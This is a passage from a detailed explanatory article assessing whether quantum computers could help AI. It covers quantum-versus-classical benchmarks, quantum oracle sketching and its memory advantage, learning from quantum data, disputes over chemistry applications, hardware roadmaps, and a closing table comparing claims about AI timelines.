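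Later benchmarks have been less one-sided but haven't overturned this result. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models on telling horizontal bars from vertical stripes and on finding a route along the edges of a six-dimensional cube. It used four to six simulated qubits and deliberately kept the classical models small. The classical models were still more accurate. A quantum image network got 81.9% right, compared with 82.5% for its classical counterpart, and a quantum network for sequences got 77.5%, compared with 85.0%. On the cube, the classical programs always reached the goal, while the quantum ones succeeded 88% and 94% of the time with far fewer adjustable settings.

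The quantum image network raised fewer false alarms. Its positive classifications were correct 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the classical network. But it missed 26% of the actual positives, while the classical network missed 19%. Raising a classical model's threshold for a positive classification can often produce the same trade-off.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Performance Analysis of Quantum Support Vector Classifiers and Quantum Neural Networks* (2025) found that quantum and classical models performed about equally well on a small dataset of iris flower measurements, though the variational circuit was the least accurate. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports that quantum models beat classical ones at recognising MNIST handwritten digits, and that their advantage grew with the amount of data.

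Bowles and colleagues had warned about this collection of digit images in particular. Each image has 784 pixels, too many for most quantum simulations, so researchers often shrink the images or process them first with a classical network. When the images are shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set. Good classical networks classify about 99.4% of the original images correctly, so a quantum model can do only slightly better. A quantum model's win over a weaker classical model is therefore hard to interpret.

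If a classical computer can simulate the quantum model, a small benchmark can't demonstrate a computational advantage. It can only show that the model's built-in assumptions suit the data. According to *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), unstructured quantum layers show gains mainly at small scale, and the credible candidates for larger gains are designs with theoretical guarantees that they are both trainable and hard to simulate. Tomašev and colleagues think the field should move from benchmarks borrowed from classical machine learning to scientific problems with quantum data.

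### The size of circuits trained on hardware

Researchers have trained only tiny quantum networks on quantum hardware. Mathur and colleagues trained a 16-qubit circuit on a machine made by IonQ, whose employees took part in the work. The circuit was part of a larger classical network and filled in missing values of one measurement in intensive-care records. They trained the earlier layers separately and used the device to adjust only the last one, which has eight gates with one angle each.

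The researchers tested the completed records by using them to predict which patients survived. The score was the probability that the prediction ranks a random survivor as more likely to survive than a random patient who died, so guessing gives 0.5. The hybrid network scored 0.715, and the best fully classical method scored 0.718. The hybrid network's scores varied more between runs than that method's, but less than those of a classical network of the same small width. This shows that training on quantum hardware can work without an obvious loss of quality, but not that the quantum part improved on classical methods.

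Other experiments are on a similar scale:

- Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum neural network equipped with backpropagation on a qudit processor*, trained a network on a single calcium ion, using more than two of its energy levels, and classified 95.7% of a set of test images correctly.
- *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Recognizing Quantum Phases* (2026) describes a 17-qubit chip that identified a type of quantum state with over 99% accuracy from ten measurements.
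- For *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* (2025), researchers trained an image classifier in simulation and used quantum computers only to run it.

Huang and colleagues' 68-qubit model is larger, but a classical computer did the training for its main task.

Some openly available language models have about a trillion weights, more than a hundred billion times as many as the eight angles that Mathur and colleagues adjusted on the device. The number of settings is an imperfect measure because each gate acts on a state with 65,536 amplitudes, but a laptop can store that many amplitudes in about a megabyte. To train a trillion angles with the standard method, a quantum computer would have to run two trillion different circuits for every update. Even if it ran a million circuits a second and measured each only once, one update would take 23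 days.

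## Quantum oracle sketching and its memory advantage on ordinary data

Quantum linear algebra needs ordinary data in superposition. This is usually supposed to be supplied by QRAM, which needs hardware that grows in proportion to the dataset. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative called quantum oracle sketching in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. The quantum computer reads ordinary records one at a time, uses each to change its state slightly, then discards it. They proved that, for some standard kinds of data analysis, this takes exponentially less memory than any classical method. It is the strongest case so far that quantum computers could help with ordinary data, because the tasks are familiar and the proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for classical computers.

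### Building a query from single samples

Suppose a table holds a 0 or a 1 at each of N addresses, and a source keeps sending randomly chosen entries, each consisting of an address and its bit. A quantum query to the table has to flip the sign of the amplitude at every address that holds a 1, which for a complex number is the same as a turn through 180°. The quantum computer makes this turn in many small steps:

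1. Choose the number of samples, M, to spend on the query.
2. When a sample arrives with the bit 1, turn the amplitude at its address by 180° × N/M and leave the others alone. If the bit is 0, do nothing.
3. Discard the sample and wait for the next.
4. After M samples, each address has come up about M/N times, so the amplitudes at addresses that hold a 1 have turned by about 180° in total.

Take the four-bit memory from the beginning, which held 0, 1, 1, 0, and spend 400 samples on the query. Each step is then 1.8°. A typical run might look like this:

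| Address | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Samples received | 93 | 108 | 102 | 97 |
| Total turn | 0° | 194.4° | 183.6° | 0° |
| Turn in an exact query | 0° | 180° | 180° | 0° |

After an exact query and a final round of Hadamard gates, a measurement would never return 00, but here it does about 0.6% of the time, which is also the average error for 400 samples. With 4,000 samples, the average error would be about 0.06%. The qubits only need to index the table's addresses, so a table with a million entries needs 20 qubits regardless of the number of samples.

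This result is surprising because random data act on the qubits like noise. For random operations in general, keeping the noise low takes about N² samples per query, which Zhao and colleagues say would remove any advantage. Here each sample affects only its own address, so errors at different addresses don't compound, and a number of samples proportional to N is enough. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) gives an explicit bound. For a table with a million entries, about two billion samples, or 2,000 per entry, guarantee that one query changes no measured probability by more than half a percentage point.

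An algorithm with Q queries needs fresh samples for each of them. Each query must also be Q times as accurate, because the errors add up, and so takes Q times as many samples. For a total error of ε, the number of samples is therefore proportional to

NQ²/ε

The number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries, so ten queries need a hundred times as many samples as one, or about 200 billion for the table with a million entries. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of turning random samples into queries can improve on this scaling.

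### Three tasks with an exponential gap

The full method extends from tables of bits to lists and matrices, and supplies them to existing quantum algorithms, such as those for linear systems. Zhao and colleagues proved an exponential gap in memory for three tasks:

| Task | What each sample contains | What the machine must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | One non-zero entry of the matrix and one entry of the right-hand side | A summary of the solution, such as the heat given off by part of a power grid |
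| Classification | One item's features and its label, such as the words of a film review and whether it is positive | The label of a new item |
| Dimension reduction | One item's features, such as the activity of a cell's genes | A new item's position along the direction in which the data vary most |

For a linear system with N unknowns, a quantum computer whose working memory is a power of log N can do the task with about N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. No classical machine with a working memory of N^0.99, or N to any other power below 1, can do it with that many samples. With a trillion unknowns, N^0.99 is about 760 billion, while log₂ N is 40. For the other two tasks, memory depends in the same way on the number of features, and the number of samples depends on the number of items.

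The theorems require that the data be sparse, that linear systems have a small condition number, and that a new item not lie too close to the border between the two labels. The gap widens if the data drift over time while the right answer stays roughly the same, because a classical machine below the required size then needs a number of samples that grows faster than any fixed power of N.

The other usual obstacle is getting the answer out of the quantum computer. Zhao and colleagues measure many copies of the solution in randomly chosen ways and store the results on a classical computer. An ordinary program can then use these results to label any number of new items, provided the items are sparse. The quantum computer therefore produces a compact classical model that a classical machine would need far more memory to build from the same samples.

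### Why computing time doesn't matter

Most expected quantum advantages would disappear if somebody found fast classical algorithms for everything quantum computers do quickly. The memory advantage would remain, because its proof is based on how much information a classical computer must store rather than how many steps it must take.

In the hard cases behind the proof, the useful information is scattered over blocks of about N noisy samples, and the machine has to combine each block with the next. A classical machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to another. After M samples it has passed about M/N boundaries, so it has gathered at most S × M/N bits. Suppose a classical algorithm would need Q_C queries to solve the problem. Leaving out constants, the machine then has to satisfy

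S × M/N ≥ Q_C

The quantum computer uses about NQ² samples, so a classical machine that gets the same number needs a memory of at least

S ≥ Q_C/Q²

It may compute for as long as it likes between samples, but it can't compute with information it has already thrown away.

The formula also shows which speed-ups lead to a memory saving. Grover's search takes about √N queries instead of N, so the ratio is 1 and the formula guarantees no memory saving. Zhao and colleagues instead use Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one list of signs is closely related to the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can solve it with a few queries, while a classical one needs almost N. They show how to rewrite Forrelation as a linear system, a classification task or a dimension-reduction task.

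Real data may never be as hard as the cases in the proof. Zhao and colleagues correctly argue that their method works on every dataset that meets the conditions, and that any classical method with the same generality must also handle the hard cases. But someone sorting film reviews only needs a method that works on film reviews. Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, also point out that the samples in the proof arrive in specially structured blocks, neither independently nor in uniformly random order.

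Two of Zhao's co-authors, Ryan Babbush and Jarrod McClean, wrote in an earlier paper that they knew of no promising practical use of the 2008 linear-systems algorithm that gave more than a quadratic speed-up (quoted in the 2026 newsletter article *Quantum advantage on classical data*). This is a further reason for doubt, because without such a use, the formula doesn't guarantee a saving on any practical linear system.

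### The tests on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues looked for the advantage in real data, using IMDb film reviews, gene activity in 68,000 blood cells, newsgroup posts and a set of chemical compounds. They ran a standard classical calculation on ordinary computers and used a formula to work out how many qubits the quantum version would need. They did not run or simulate the quantum algorithm, which provably reaches the same answer as the classical calculation given enough samples. For 50,000 reviews with 100,000 different words, none of which appears in more than about 30,000 reviews, the formula gives about 55 qubits. Separately, they simulated the loading step for small tables, lists and matrices, and the errors matched the theory.

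They then measured how much memory classical methods need to reach the same accuracy, counting each stored number or logical qubit as one unit. The quantum version needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Methods that store the whole dataset needed about a million times as much memory, and streaming methods, which update a running model and discard each record, needed about ten thousand times as much.

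The streaming methods save memory by randomly merging words into a smaller number of groups, which lowers accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also tried two methods that track the most informative words separately. These improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points with a medium amount of memory but by only 0.2 points with the largest amounts. They left dataset-specific methods for later work. Zhao and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that they "validate" the advantage on real data, but in the revised version they wrote only that they "provide evidence" for it.

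The comparison covers only memory, and every method could use as many samples as it needed. Zhao and colleagues admit that a naive estimate from their theorems gives "impractical" sample counts. If the signal that separates the two labels is as small as one part in 10,000, the quantum computer might have to go through the data on the order of 100 million times. With 50,000 reviews and a million reviews read per second, that would take about two months, and the tests assume the machine starts again for each new review. Zhao and colleagues expect the true number to be lower because a rough calculation can still give the right label, but checking this would require simulating the complete circuits.

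Making repeated passes over a fixed set of reviews also requires storing them somewhere. The method makes more sense for a source that keeps producing new data.

### How much memory is at stake

A million stored numbers take up about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph. Even 60 million numbers, a million for each of 60 qubits, fit into 240 megabytes. On the datasets tested, the quantum computer would use dozens of error-corrected qubits to save memory that costs almost nothing.

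The memory advantage grows with the amount of data. Zhao writes in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that a quantum computer with 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would also take "universe-scale datasets and processing time".

The quantum computer's reading speed sets a much lower limit, because a classical machine could store everything the quantum computer has read. A quantum computer that reads a million 100-byte samples per second for a year would read about 3 petabytes, which would fit on a hundred or so large hard drives. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory for the data would take a comparable number of steps, and might well finish sooner because its operations are faster.

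The theorems show that a classical machine below a certain size cannot do some tasks, which earlier arguments for quantum AI did not establish. But that size is roughly the size of the dataset, and AI companies already store their datasets.

Quantum oracle sketching would be more useful for an instrument that produces data too fast to store. Zhao's example is the Large Hadron Collider, which generates petabytes an hour and keeps perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. But one petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, and the quantum computer in the hard-drive example takes in only a tenth of a gigabyte a second. Parallel hardware might narrow this gap, since the small rotations within a query can be done in any order.

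### Turning the method into circuits

Each small rotation is hard to carry out because singling out one address involves all the qubits that number the addresses. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, compiled a small example with DNA sequences into gates. The example had 512 addresses, nine qubits and 1,024 samples, and each rotation took about a thousand two-qubit gates. The full circuit had about 1.09 million layers of gates.

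Merging repeated rotations at the same address reduced the depth to about 418,000 layers for one query. For eight queries the depth was still 962,000, because only rotations within the same query can be merged. Even the shorter circuit has 398,000 two-qubit gates, so a rate of one error per thousand gates would produce about 400 errors. Markidis concludes that such circuits are impractical on present devices.

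Compiling the samples into a circuit beforehand also loses the memory guarantee, because a classical computer then has to store the circuit. To keep the guarantee, the quantum computer must accept new data during a calculation without losing its quantum state. Most current machines instead run complete programs that users submit in batches.

Markidis also ran a larger, noise-free simulation in which the task was to match each of 32 DNA sequences with another descended from the same parent sequence. With one query, 8,192 samples were enough for 99% accuracy, although the data contained about 16,000 overlapping four-letter stretches and the similarity scores were still inexact. This supports the expectation that real tasks need fewer samples than the theorems suggest. With the total number of samples fixed, the error grew roughly with the square of the number of queries, increasing about fourfold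 from two queries to four and again from four to eight.

### Later results on streaming data

Bouland and colleagues have since proved an exponential memory advantage for data in random order. Their data stream lists the values of a random function, and the task is to find a string from an error-correcting code for which the function assigns 1 to every entry. ChatGPT 6 Astra supplied the first sketch of the proof that classical machines need exponentially more memory. The result doesn't require the specially structured blocks, but its problem is much further from everyday data analysis than classification.

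Wang and Yang (2026), in *Exponential Quantum Space Advantage for Approximating Max-kSAT in the Streaming Setting*, studied how to estimate the largest number of conditions such as "A or not B" in a long list that can be true at once. With n variables and about log⁵ n qubits, a quantum computer can guarantee an estimate of at least 74.26% of the true maximum. A classical streaming method needs at least about √n bits to guarantee noticeably more than 70.71%. Leaving out constants, log⁵ n is smaller than √n only when there are more than about 5 × 10¹⁷ variables. For a million variables, the formulas give 3.2 million qubits and 1,000 bits, so an exponential advantage in theory can be a large disadvantage at ordinary sizes. For some closely related problems, Wang and Yang list earlier proofs that quantum memory gives no advantage.

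Chakrabarti and colleagues proved a fourth-power gap in queries for dense matrices, which is large enough to suggest a memory gap as well. For their hard systems of N equations, a classical algorithm needs about N² queries and a quantum one about √N. From these numbers, Zhao and colleagues' formulas give a rough estimate of N bits for the classical memory. But the matrix has N² entries, so the quantum computer would have to read about N³ samples. For a million equations, it would read about 10¹⁸ samples to save about 125 kilobytes of memory.

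Gülbahar's application is to sensors, such as a million simple ones dropped over a disaster area. The sensors erase their readings before anyone has mapped which of them are neighbours, and the receiver has to tell whether neighbours mostly agree. For N sensors, a classical receiver's memory must grow at least as √N in the worst case, while a quantum receiver's memory need only grow as log N. If the map comes first, a classical receiver can watch a few random pairs and also needs only about log N. For a million sensors, √N is only 1,000, while one version whose error rates Gülbahar calculates uses 112 registers of at least 20 qubits each. Gülbahar doesn't claim a near-term gain in hardware.

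Reading an answer from a quantum memory destroys the stored state, a weakness examined in *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026). For one standard problem, Voronova proved that answering m questions from a single stored message takes on the order of m qubits, as long as m isn't too large. A small quantum memory can still answer many questions if fresh data arrive between them, because the machine can rebuild its state each time. Voronova also proved that quantum memory gives no exponential saving for some questions about large networks, even when the data arrive in random order.

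### Linear models and language models

The classifier in Zhao's theorems is a linear model. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The dimension-reduction method is linear too. Neural networks replaced such models in most of AI because they can learn patterns that a single weighted sum can't express, such as a word that reverses the meaning of the next one.

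Zhao says in the Quantum Frontiers post that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. Zhao compares quantum AI today with machine learning before neural networks became dominant, when researchers relied on methods they could analyse because they lacked the computing power to experiment freely. Quantum methods may follow the same path, but the comparison is not evidence that they will.

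Extending the theorems to language models would also raise a new difficulty. Much of a language model's memory holds its weights, which it needs for every token it writes. If a quantum state held the weights and producing each token destroyed that state, the machine would have to rebuild it from training data every time. Zhao and colleagues avoid this for linear models by extracting a small classical model that an ordinary computer can reuse. Nobody has shown how to do the same for a language model.

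## Quantum experiments and simulations as a source of data for AI

Many proposed quantum advantages shrink or vanish because loading ordinary data into a quantum computer takes so much work. That isn't a problem if the data are already quantum states. Researchers have proved exponential advantages in learning from quantum data and demonstrated large ones in the laboratory.

### Measuring two copies together

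*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science* in 2022) reports the best-known demonstration. A source keeps producing copies of the same unknown state of n qubits. An experimenter can measure each qubit along one of three directions, called X, Y and Z, and gets +1 or −1. The state contains a hidden pattern of directions, one per qubit, such as X, Z, Y for three qubits. If the experimenter measures along these directions and multiplies the results, the product is the same 97.5% of the time. For any other set of directions, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1. After the measurements are over, the experimenter is given two candidate patterns and has to say which one the state contained.

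A conventional experiment measures each copy separately. With 20 qubits there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of measurement directions, and measuring along the wrong set reveals almost nothing about the pattern. More elaborate measurements do better, but Huang and colleagues proved that the number of copies needed still grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

With a quantum memory, the experimenter can keep one copy until the next arrives, then perform a Bell measurement on each pair of matching qubits. This shows whether the two qubits agree along X, Y and Z all at once, but doesn't give either qubit's own result. The experimenter can later use these answers to calculate a score for any pattern. The hidden pattern scores +1 about 95% of the time, compared with half the time for any other pattern. On perfect hardware, ten pairs of copies would usually be enough to tell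 two candidates apart, however large n is.

The researchers ran the test on Google's Sycamore chip with up to 20 qubits per copy, or 40 in total. The chip misread each qubit 3% to 7% of the time. Even so, at 20 qubits the quantum method needed about 10,000 times fewer measurements to be right 70% of the time, according to McClean and Huang's (2022) blog post about the work, *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments*. The conventional method didn't reach 70% within 5,000 experiments for ten or more qubits, so the factor of 10,000 relies on a calculation of how many it would have needed.

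In a second test, a program had to sort unknown physical processes by whether they obey a certain time-reversal symmetry. It separated the two kinds clearly after 500 runs with quantum memory, each using the process twice, but not after 1,000 conventional runs.

In both tests, classical software did the learning, and the quantum hardware only supplied better data. For the first, the researchers trained an ordinary neural network on simulated data for fewer than eight qubits, and it then found the pattern in real data for up to 20. Faster classical chips couldn't have replaced the quantum hardware, because single-copy measurements don't contain enough information.

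McClean and Huang call the experiment "contrived" because the researchers prepared the state themselves and pretended not to know it. A real application would need a sensor that passes quantum states from the outside world to a quantum computer intact. Such a setup may also rarely be needed. Altman (2022) points out in *Learning from memories of quantum states* that repeating measurements and averaging the results is not a serious problem in most experiments.

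### Sensors with a little quantum processing

Later experiments used equipment closer to real sensors. In *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*, Liu, Brunel and colleagues (2025) entangled pairs of light pulses, sent one pulse from each pair through a process that shifted it at random, and measured both together. They learned a process covering 100 pulses from about ten million samples. They estimate that a conventional scheme without entanglement would need 7 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than twenty million years to collect. They extrapolated that estimate from smaller cases, and they have no proof that every conventional method would do so badly. They did prove an advantage for a separate test, telling two families of such processes apart.

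Kannan, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit*, used just one controllable qubit, attached to a microwave cavity, to study a classical signal made up of random pushes on the field in the cavity. The aim was to detect fine ripples in how often pushes of different sizes occur. About 100 measurements gave the right answer 70% of the time, while any standard sensor of the same energy would need ten million times as many. A standard sensor can match this by using more energy, so the advantage is greatest where a stronger probe isn't practical. In simulations, a similar receiver with three qubits decoded very weak radio signals with about 10,000 times fewer measurements than a classical one.

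These results are the best evidence that quantum hardware can be used to learn things that classical hardware can't in a reasonable time. But they concern quantum hardware used as a measuring instrument. An AI system could use the instrument's output, as it could a telescope photograph, without running on quantum hardware itself.

### Quantum computers as a source of training data

In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), the physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven of Google propose a broader use. They compare a quantum computer to a programmable physics or chemistry laboratory. The quantum computer would calculate how molecules and materials behave, and classical AI would learn from the results.

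Chemists already do something similar with classical computers. They calculate the energy of a molecule for many arrangements of its atoms, then train a neural network to predict the energy of new arrangements almost instantly. The network can be only as accurate as the calculations it learned from. Those calculations are least reliable when the electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that no electron can be described separately from the others. An exact description then needs exponentially more amplitudes as the molecule grows, but a quantum computer can hold them in a modest number of qubits.

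Spiropulu and Neven also give an example from nuclear fusion. Engineers need to know how hot, dense fuel slows the fast particles that heat it. Experiments under these conditions last less than a billionth of a second, and they estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could simulate the fuel instead.

Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that data from quantum computers can make classical models more powerful than classical computation alone. This matters in practice only if the quantum computer calculates something useful that classical machines can't, and the classical model can generalise from the examples.

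### Motion and lowest-energy states

How well a quantum computer can do the first part depends on the question. To follow the motion of a system, it prepares the starting state and applies gates that imitate the forces between the particles over many short time steps. Chemists more often want the ground state, which has the lowest energy and largely determines a molecule's shape and stability. In *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, Huang and colleagues also discuss an intermediate problem, finding a local minimum, which is a state whose energy no small change can lower, even though states with lower energy may exist. A system in a cold environment settles into a local minimum.

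| Task | Quantum computer | Classical computer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow motion from a state that is easy to prepare | Efficient | Probably inefficient in the worst case |
| Cool to a local minimum | Efficient | Probably inefficient in the worst case |
| Find the ground state | Probably inefficient in the worst case, but feasible from a good starting guess | Probably inefficient in the worst case, but good approximations exist for many molecules |

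"Probably" in the first two rows rests on the common belief that classical computers can't efficiently simulate every quantum computer.

Simulation problems that are hard for classical computers in the worst case may be easy in typical cases. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, Babbush, King and colleagues at Google (2025) explain that a state must be highly entangled to be hard to simulate, but such states tend to scramble. Most measurable quantities then settle close to an average that a classical program can guess. The researchers know of few simulation problems that have both a convincing exponential quantum advantage in typical cases and an answer that others can check.

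### The dispute over chemistry

The implications for chemistry were discussed in the comments on a July 2026 blog post by Aaronson, *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. Aaronson's example was producing ammonia for fertiliser, where quantum computers might help chemists find a process that uses less energy. A commenter called Vladimir, a former computational physicist, objected that this requires finding ground states, for which no efficient quantum method is known without strong extra assumptions.

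The usual method starts from a guess at the ground state and measures its energy. The chance of getting the true lowest energy depends on how much the guess overlaps with the ground state. If the chance is one in two, a few attempts are enough, but if it is one in a trillion, the method is impractical.

Aaronson replied that the chemists he trusts range from cautiously excited to very excited. They also care about motion, for instance in reaction rates, and they expect a good guess to give more than Grover's square-root speedup in many cases. Vladimir answered that simulating a reaction also requires a realistic starting state, and that a method can be faster than Grover's and still take exponentially long.

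Vladimir also objected that an exact energy is commercially useful only if it changes which catalyst a chemist tries. Chemists test promising candidates in the laboratory anyway, so the quantum computer would have to find a good catalyst that classical methods had wrongly rated too poor to test. But the quantum method needs a good classical guess to start from, and where classical methods can provide one, they are less likely to be badly wrong.

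This tension is real but not decisive, because a guess can be too inaccurate for a chemist to use and still be good enough for a quantum computer to start from. Suppose a guess is 90% ground state and 10% a state with one electronvolt more energy. Its average energy is 0.1 electronvolts too high, and an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold at room temperature. A quantum computer starting from the same guess would find the correct energy nine times in ten.

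Babbush and colleagues think FeMoco, the part of an enzyme with which bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, is such a case. No classical method has calculated its electronic structure accurately enough, but researchers know how to prepare a state with a very high overlap. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that such molecules are relatively rare in industry. They find more promising cases among solid materials, but simulating these requires larger quantum computers. They also note that drug development is slow mainly because of clinical trials, not a shortage of candidate molecules.

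Vladimir is right that no theorem guarantees an exponential advantage for the ground states chemists care about. But chemists need answers for particular molecules, and for a few of these the case for a quantum computer is good. Vladimir also expects a large, reliable quantum computer to produce new science. He objects to the claim that major commercial uses are imminent.

Quantinuum's *Teaching AI with Quantum Data* (2026) describes an attempt to use classical AI to produce better starting states. Quantinuum, NVIDIA and Pfizer used a transformer to generate circuits that prepare molecular ground states, and tested the approach on Quantinuum's Helios quantum computer. Designing circuits for molecules too large to simulate classically is still a long-term aim.

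### How much classical machine learning can take over

Classical machine learning can already do much of this. Chemists can improve a model trained on many fast calculations by adding a few slow, accurate ones. Huang, Broughton and colleagues mention a proof that, under certain conditions, classical models can learn to predict ground states from measurements of similar quantum systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years. Real molecules obey quantum mechanics exactly, so a good experiment can supply the same kind of data as a perfect quantum computer. Quantum computers would therefore be most useful where experiments are impractical, as with the fusion fuel.

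Babbush and colleagues divide problems with a quantum advantage into two groups, and the proposal is likely to suit only the first. That group, which includes FeMoco and some models of materials, has a limited number of distinct cases. Once a quantum computer has solved enough of them, a classical model might learn to handle the rest. In the second group, solving many cases gives almost no information about the next, so the quantum advantage is probably permanent.

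If a model can generalise from its training data, classical AI needs a quantum computer at first but may later manage without one. Otherwise the data don't help, and the AI system would have to send each new problem to a quantum computer. The researchers' list of problems where models can't generalise contains mostly number theory and abstract puzzles. Only one entry comes from quantum simulation, and it concerns random circuits, not molecules.

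### Whether the demonstrations on noisy machines stand

All these plans need better hardware than today's noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) devices. The philosopher Amit Hagar argued in a July 2026 preprint, *The NISQ Trap*, that all but one of these devices' flagship demonstrations had failed within eighteen months. In each case, he wrote, researchers had reproduced the result classically, found that it had an easy structure, or proved that classical computers could simulate it. He attributed the failures to an overlap between the circuits that noisy hardware runs well and those that classical algorithms handle well.

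In his reply, Aaronson maintains that Google and Quantinuum have run random circuits on about 100 qubits that no known classical method can simulate. Hagar pointed to a theorem that noise eventually makes such circuits easier to simulate, however deep they are. But the theorem depends on an assumption about how correlations decay, and Hagar accepts that nobody has reproduced the experiments' full output. Aaronson's argument is stronger, because a result about very large circuits is not a simulation of the circuits researchers actually ran. Both agree that the real goal is fault tolerance.

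Random circuits hardly matter for training AI, because their output is a list of samples that nobody can efficiently check and that has no known use as data about nature. A useful simulation produces a number that another quantum computer or an experiment can confirm. The record of such simulations is closer to Hagar's description. Babbush and colleagues recount that other groups soon challenged claims by IBM and D-Wave in 2024, and that classical computers have since simulated a 2025 result from Quantinuum.

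Google's OTOC experiment has held up, and Hagar names it as his exception. An OTOC, or out-of-time-order correlator, measures how a disturbance spreads. Google's Willow chip ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured the effect on another qubit. In its 2025 paper on the experiment, Google estimates that the hardest version, with 65 qubits, took the chip about two hours and would take the Frontier supercomputer about three years. Spiropulu and Neven call this the first algorithm relevant to AI on which a quantum computer has beaten supercomputers. They consider it relevant because similar calculations can help work out a molecule's shape from magnetic measurements. But the three-year estimate is for random circuits, and the work on real molecules has so far involved small ones, though researchers hope to extend it to proteins.

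Aaronson also cites simulations of the Fermi-Hubbard model, in which electrons hop around a grid and repel each other when two share a site. Physicists use the model to study unusual superconductors. Classical computers can handle a single row of sites fairly easily but struggle with a two-dimensional grid. Aaronson writes that in some cases the best available estimates now apparently come from quantum computers.

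Vladimir doubted that physicists had learned much from these simulations. With ChatGPT's help, he found 38 papers on the two-dimensional model that had appeared since the company Phasecraft posted two such simulations in October 2025. None cited either simulation. The simulations had not yet become a standard source of data, but nine months is a short time for a result to spread, so the lack of citations doesn't show that they are useless.

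### The machines and their roadmaps

Digital Journal's *Quantum leap* (2026), an AFP story from November, describes a field that is accelerating after "several dashed predictions" and is now expected to have practical uses within years. Quantinuum's 2025 paper on Helios is more specific, reporting 98 qubits and about eight errors per 10,000 two-qubit gates. At that rate, a circuit with 1,000 such gates has a 45% chance of running without a gate error, and one with 10,000 has almost no chance.

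Longer calculations need logical qubits. In 2024 Google reported that it had stored one on Willow using 101 physical qubits, with an error rate of 0.14% per round of correction. Each step up in code size roughly halved the error rate, as the threshold theorem predicts for good enough hardware. If that trend continued, an error rate of one in a million would require about 1,500 physical qubits per logical qubit, and one in a trillion about 8,000. Better physical qubits would reduce these numbers considerably.

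The trend could also break. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long predicted that errors on entangled qubits will be correlated in a way that defeats error correction. Aaronson considers this refuted, because the accuracy of whole circuits matches what independent gate errors would produce. Kalai replied in the comments that this accuracy measures only how often no error occurs, not whether errors occur together. Google's test is more direct evidence against Kalai, because strongly correlated errors should have stopped the larger codes from helping. But another commenter noted a 14% gap between the improvement Google's simulations predicted and the improvement it measured, so some of the noise remains unexplained.

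No quantum computer design is best at everything. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) explains that trapped-ion machines such as Helios are more accurate than superconducting chips like Willow but orders of magnitude slower. Neutral-atom machines have many qubits but are less accurate, though improving. Speed matters for producing training data because each data point requires many runs.

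Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones from 21 companies, of which 27 are complete, 21 are pending and two have slipped. This record may overstate how well companies meet their targets, because the list includes achievements that nobody had forecast. For example, it counts Atom Computing's array of 1,180 qubits as a milestone delivered in 2023, citing the announcement in which the company revealed the array. Some results also rest on a company's word alone. Kalai, by contrast, says that researchers' goals in error correction for the next three to five years resemble those they set in 2013.

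Babbush and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no quantum computer had yet shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. They estimate that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take about 1,400 logical qubits, made from a million physical ones, running for a week. Better algorithms reduce how much the hardware must improve, and over the past decade they have cut the estimated resources for both code-breaking and simulating FeMoco by orders of magnitude.

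## Whether quantum computing changes when advanced AI arrives

If advanced AI needs quantum hardware, it can't arrive before that hardware does. If quantum computers only help, they could make advanced AI arrive anywhere from days to years sooner. The eight cases differ on whether advanced AI needs quantum hardware, so they have different implications for timing.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Kind of claim | What advanced AI would have to wait for if the case were right |
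|---|---|---|
| Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem | Impossible on any computer, classical or quantum | An undiscovered theory of physics and a machine that uses it |
| The quantum brain | Impossible in the original Orch OR theory; for Pearce, impossible only for a unified mind | Hardware with the right quantum states, but only if ability depends on them |
| Frequency-fractal computing | Presented as impossible, but the clique problem shows at most a high cost | A working resonance computer |
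| Chapman and Dettmers on computing power | Presented by Dettmers as impossible, but argued from cost | Large fault-tolerant quantum computers and an algorithm for training AI on them |
| Quantum linear algebra | Help with speed | Nothing |
| Quantum neural networks | Help with speed or the size of models | Nothing |
| Quantum oracle sketching | Help with memory | Nothing |
| Quantum data | Help with the number of measurements | Nothing |

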